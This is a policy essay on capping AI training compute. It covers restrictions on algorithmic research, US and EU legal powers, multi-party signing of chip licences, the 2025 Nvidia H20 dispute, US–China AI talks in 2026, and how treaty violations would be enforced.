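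Eventually the limit might have to cover consumer hardware. Suppose a gaming computer does a tenth as much useful work as an H100, or about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would come within that computer's reach in about 12 years. If it falls tenfold each year, that would take about six years. An ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would come within reach in about six years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

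These dates are rough and probably too early, because the model would also have to fit in the computer's memory, and the fast rates may not last. Epoch AI observes that a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with how similar their designs are. But even a slower trend would eventually make a cap based on supervising data centres ineffective. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

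### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. They worry about sudden advances as much as steady ones. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required compute 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a cap too high before regulators had time to lower it.

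The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to look for violations, as they would for hidden data centres.

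Restricting research would protect the cap better than repeatedly lowering it, but it has serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea", that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, and that a government could abuse its power to track researchers. The rules would also be difficult to enforce. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes. A mistake would be hard to correct, because an algorithm can't be withdrawn once it has been published.

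The plan also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems could do it themselves, interviewing scientists would reveal much less. Governments would then have to monitor how people use existing models, which MIRI's treaty is designed to avoid.

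## Who would control the limits, and would governments accept them?

No government yet has all the legal powers a compute cap would require, such as the power to set the cap, refuse a licence or restrict research. The US government's powers are strongest over chips that leave the country and weakest over chips that American companies use at home.

### What American law already allows

The Commerce Department can refuse permission to export an advanced chip, so it can also allow the export on condition that the chip has certain features. Its rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including those TSMC makes. The department could probably use these powers to require usage licences on exported accelerators, but it could not use them to control a chip that an American company buys and runs in Texas.

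President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must periodically renew, to make companies report large training runs. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer compute reporting, although nobody tested the system on a company with a reason to cheat. Using the same law to forbid a training run would be a much bigger step. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic importance, and whether to cap one of the country's fastest-growing industries would surely be such a question.

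| Measure | Existing American power | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on exported chips | Export licensing | Probably not |
| Reports on large training runs | Defense Production Act, while it remains in force | Probably not |
| Security features on chips sold at home | None that is clear | Yes |
| A ban on training above a cap | None that is clear | Yes |
| Moving private chips to monitored sites | Compulsory purchase, if Congress authorises and funds it | Yes |

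Congress could probably pass such laws under its power to regulate commerce. Owners would then raise constitutional objections about property, searches and speech.

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest using this power to move American chips into monitored buildings. At $30,000 each, a million H100s would cost $30 billion. A rule that left the chips with their owners and stopped only the largest runs would be much cheaper, because courts rarely order compensation for a regulation that leaves property with most of its value.

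Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for searches: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector present. These are good precedents for putting an inspector in a data centre, but weaker ones for what the inspector would do there. For every run above 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI treaty would give officials supervised access to all the training code and data, which might include medical records or private messages. The officials could not take storage devices away, and a log would record what they looked at.

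The speech objection applies mainly to the treaty's limits on research. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so nobody knows whether such a law is constitutional for physics, let alone for machine learning. A chip that stops at a set number of operations raises a much smaller speech problem, because it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing an idea.

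#### Privacy

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) compares a government monitor on a chip with the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help it unlock a terrorist suspect's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could settle whether the government can force a company to give such help. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio expect chip companies to resist in the same way, even if the monitor collects no personal data.

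Their remedy is to collect very little, such as whether a run has passed a threshold or a snapshot of the model's weights, and never the training data. Reporting whether a run has passed a threshold is harmless, but a snapshot of the weights is a copy of the most valuable thing an AI company owns. Shavit's scheme, which saves only a fingerprint of the weights, would be safer.

### What the European Union could do

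The European Commission can already lower the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but exceeding the threshold only places extra duties on a model's developer. The Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market, but that power applies to finished models and would not stop a training run in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The Act exempts military systems and models built purely for scientific research, both of which a cap would have to cover.

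A ban on training above a limit would require a new law, proposed by the Commission and passed by the European Parliament and the member governments. The same procedure could make security features a condition of selling accelerators in Europe. Europe's greatest influence over the supply chain comes through ASML, but member states issue their own export licences, so decisions about exporting ASML's machines belong mainly to the Dutch government. Britain has less law to build on. Ansari describes Britain's approach as voluntary, with a government institute testing models if their developers agree.

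### Who could authorise computation?

The chip manufacturer is the easiest choice to control the limits because it already signs its chips' firmware. Aguirre's plan would let it act as custodian. But a manufacturer earns its money from the customers it would have to refuse. It must also obey its home government, so a foreign buyer would reasonably treat limits controlled by Nvidia as controlled by the US government.

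A single government could act faster than an international agency and has more authority to punish. It could also favour its own companies, or threaten to withhold licences during a trade dispute. An international agency would be more neutral, but governments would have to create it first. Bernabei and colleagues note that the first American plan for international control of nuclear material came in 1946, and that serious talks started only after a speech by President Eisenhower seven years later. The International Atomic Energy Agency's founding statute then took three years to negotiate and another to come into force.

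The remaining option is for several governments to hold keys and sign together. The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposes this for the rules inside guarantee processors. A chip would accept new rules only if all the agreed parties had signed them, so no single government could change the rules on another's chips.

#### How many signatures?

If *n* parties hold keys and a licence needs *m* signatures, any *m* parties acting together can issue an improper licence, for example to let a favoured company exceed the cap. Any *n* − *m* + 1 parties can block a licence by refusing to sign.

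The table shows the effect for five parties. In this example, each party has a 10 per cent chance in any year of being willing to sign an improper licence and a 10 per cent chance of refusing to sign a proper one, independently of the others. Both figures are invented for illustration.

| Signatures needed | Parties that can block | Chance of a blockage | Chance of an improper licence |
|---|---|---|---|
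| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 41% | 0.001% |

Governments do not act independently, and this weakens a rule requiring any three of five signatures, which otherwise looks like the best compromise. If the five were the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and China, the first three could run the system alone whenever they agreed. China would have no protection and no reason to join. It would probably insist that every licence carry its signature, and the United States would insist on the same. If three signatures were required, including both of theirs, the chance of an improper licence would fall to 0.3 per cent, but the chance of a blockage would rise to 19 per cent.

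The MIRI treaty goes further. Its governing council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree before it can act. Either can also veto the technical staff's decisions.

If both governments must sign each licence, either can eventually stop the chips by refusing. A veto over changes to the cap would instead leave the cap where it is, which becomes dangerous as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical staff change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

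Designers could require different numbers of signatures for different decisions, such as two of five to renew ordinary licences and four of five to raise the cap. Honest owners would then rarely lose the use of their chips because of a political quarrel, but any two governments friendly to a violator could keep its chips running.

A veto causes the most trouble for inspections. Under the MIRI treaty, a challenge inspection needs the council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centre. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it within 12 hours. The MIRI treaty relies instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other.

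### Objections from buyers, researchers and sellers

Countries that import accelerators would depend on foreign governments for signatures. France's AI Commission complained that even the reporting duties in Biden's order would help in "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities". Bernabei and colleagues expect similar reluctance from Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are building their own AI industries. Under the MIRI treaty, such countries could be invited to the council's discussions but would have no vote unless the two founding members admitted them.

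CSIS compares the problem to the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying it, partly because they worry about American control through its software. CSIS expects chip buyers to look for alternatives too, perhaps from France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel. Switching to one seems unlikely in the next few years, since none of those countries has a substitute for TSMC's factories or Nvidia's designs. Huawei is the more realistic alternative, but it cannot yet make enough chips for China.

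Taiwan is a special case because a cap depends on its factories, but China does not recognise its government. Scher and colleagues offer a workable precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it follows the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

#### Concentration of power

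A body that can stop large computations could be dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because without a treaty perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely soon. Anyone who doubts this will see a treaty that is certain to concentrate power, in order to prevent a danger that is speculative. The safeguards they suggest, such as shared control, narrow legal powers and public reporting, would be worth having whether or not superintelligence is near.

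#### Research and sales

A university with 16 H100s could pass the MIRI treaty's monitoring threshold in 18 days and would then need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A foreign government could therefore veto some ordinary academic work, although the treaty does not restrict smaller runs and allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing.

The treaty would be even harder on chip companies. It restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them, because efficient chips use less power and are easier to hide. Nvidia and TSMC could keep making their current products, but customers would have much less reason to replace their accelerators every few years.

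Milder schemes also worry manufacturers. According to CSIS, American chipmakers are less concerned about the cost of adding features than about losing customers who see the chips as tools of American policy. Lost sales could easily exceed both the cost of designing a leading AI chip, which is more than $500 million, and the cost of the landmark servers used for location checks, which CSIS estimates at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

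### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. According to TRT World (2025), it also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied the claim. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let H20 sales resume (CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

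A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). China also had a commercial motive for summoning Nvidia, since it wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. But the suspicion of a backdoor was not absurd, because policy researchers had written that chips on sale contained many of the parts a licensing system would need. Those parts alone do not make a working lock, but a buyer who cannot inspect the firmware cannot easily confirm that a chip has no lock.

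Nvidia answered publicly in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in remote control is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments would find. It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. It rejects the comparison with phones that owners can lock after a theft, because that feature is optional and the owner controls it.

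People who propose these features have several replies. CNAS does not want a power to shut chips down at will, and an expiring licence needs no remote "off" command. According to CSIS, supporters of location checks argue that the checks do not alter a chip's performance or collect users' data. The 2024 memo on guarantee processors goes furthest. It proposes chips that are meant to work without a central registry, tracking or inspectors, though early versions would probably need inspectors.

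These replies answer the charge of secrecy, since everyone would know about the lock and outsiders could study it, but they do not fully answer the parking-brake comparison. If a foreign government declines to renew a licence, the chip stops just as surely as if someone had sent it a command to stop. Only a share in control of the licences would protect the buyer, so the H20 dispute is a stronger argument against American-controlled licences than against jointly controlled ones.

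Nvidia now supports location tracking, but it has not agreed to let any outside party shut down a chip.

### The politics of late 2026

The American government is not considering a compute cap. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The White House's proposed framework for AI legislation would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In February, the administration promoted "the rejection of global governance" at an AI summit in India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

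The administration prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The president uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, and standards for the controls are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

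Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The commitments cover how companies check their models, not how much computation they may use. Auditors working inside the companies could still help enforce a future cap on computation, because they would learn how to check training records.

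The government also has a framework for reviewing advanced models, under an executive order of 2 June. It is voluntary too, and in September ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish it.

The companies' views on limits are mixed. Bernabei and colleagues recall that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for the United States to lead the creation of an international agency to verify computation during a Senate hearing. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss. Both ideas go further toward limits than anything the White House has proposed, but neither commits OpenAI to chips that enforce a cap. Outside the industry, the Team Human campaign, launched in autumn 2026, demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

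#### Talks between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue also covers methods for testing models before release. It includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). At their September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

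When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. In the same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

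These talks give the two governments some practice in discussing AI risks, which a treaty would require, but the governments are still far from agreeing to let each other's inspectors into data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they propose building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building measures.

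### What would happen after a violation?

Within one country, a regulator could fine a company, refuse its licences or prosecute its managers. A fine may not deter a large company. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion, and a model that no competitor may legally build could be worth far more.

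Refusing licences would hurt more and require no force. It works well against one company's training cluster, but refusing them to a whole country would also stop the chips that serve hospitals and banks. Other governments might therefore hesitate to do it, and the target might not believe the threat. Refusal would have no effect on chips without working locks.

The MIRI treaty has the most detailed plan for violations by governments. A country that suspected another of a violation would notify that country and the council. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation were unsatisfactory, the council could order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. It could then require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

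Even if the council decided instantly, the procedure would take about six days, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days. That is fast by diplomatic standards but too slow for large clusters, unless inspectors are already on site or the chips stop automatically.

As a last resort, the treaty would let any member sabotage a forbidden project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors.

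None of those targets had nuclear weapons. The plan for enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to build what the treaty forbids. If either broke the treaty, it could veto any finding against itself, and the other would have to accept the violation or attack a nuclear power.

Most other proposals cover detecting violations in much more detail than responding to them. This is partly because engineers can calculate how many inspections would catch a hidden run, but nobody can calculate whether a president would order an air strike. Another reason, according to the 2024 memo on guarantee processors, is that punishment may be pointless if the violation has already caused a catastrophe. The memo therefore proposes hardware that makes violations impossible. No chip has yet met that standard, so governments would still need to agree on what to do when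 one fails.

They have not done so even for the incident channel they have agreed to set up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
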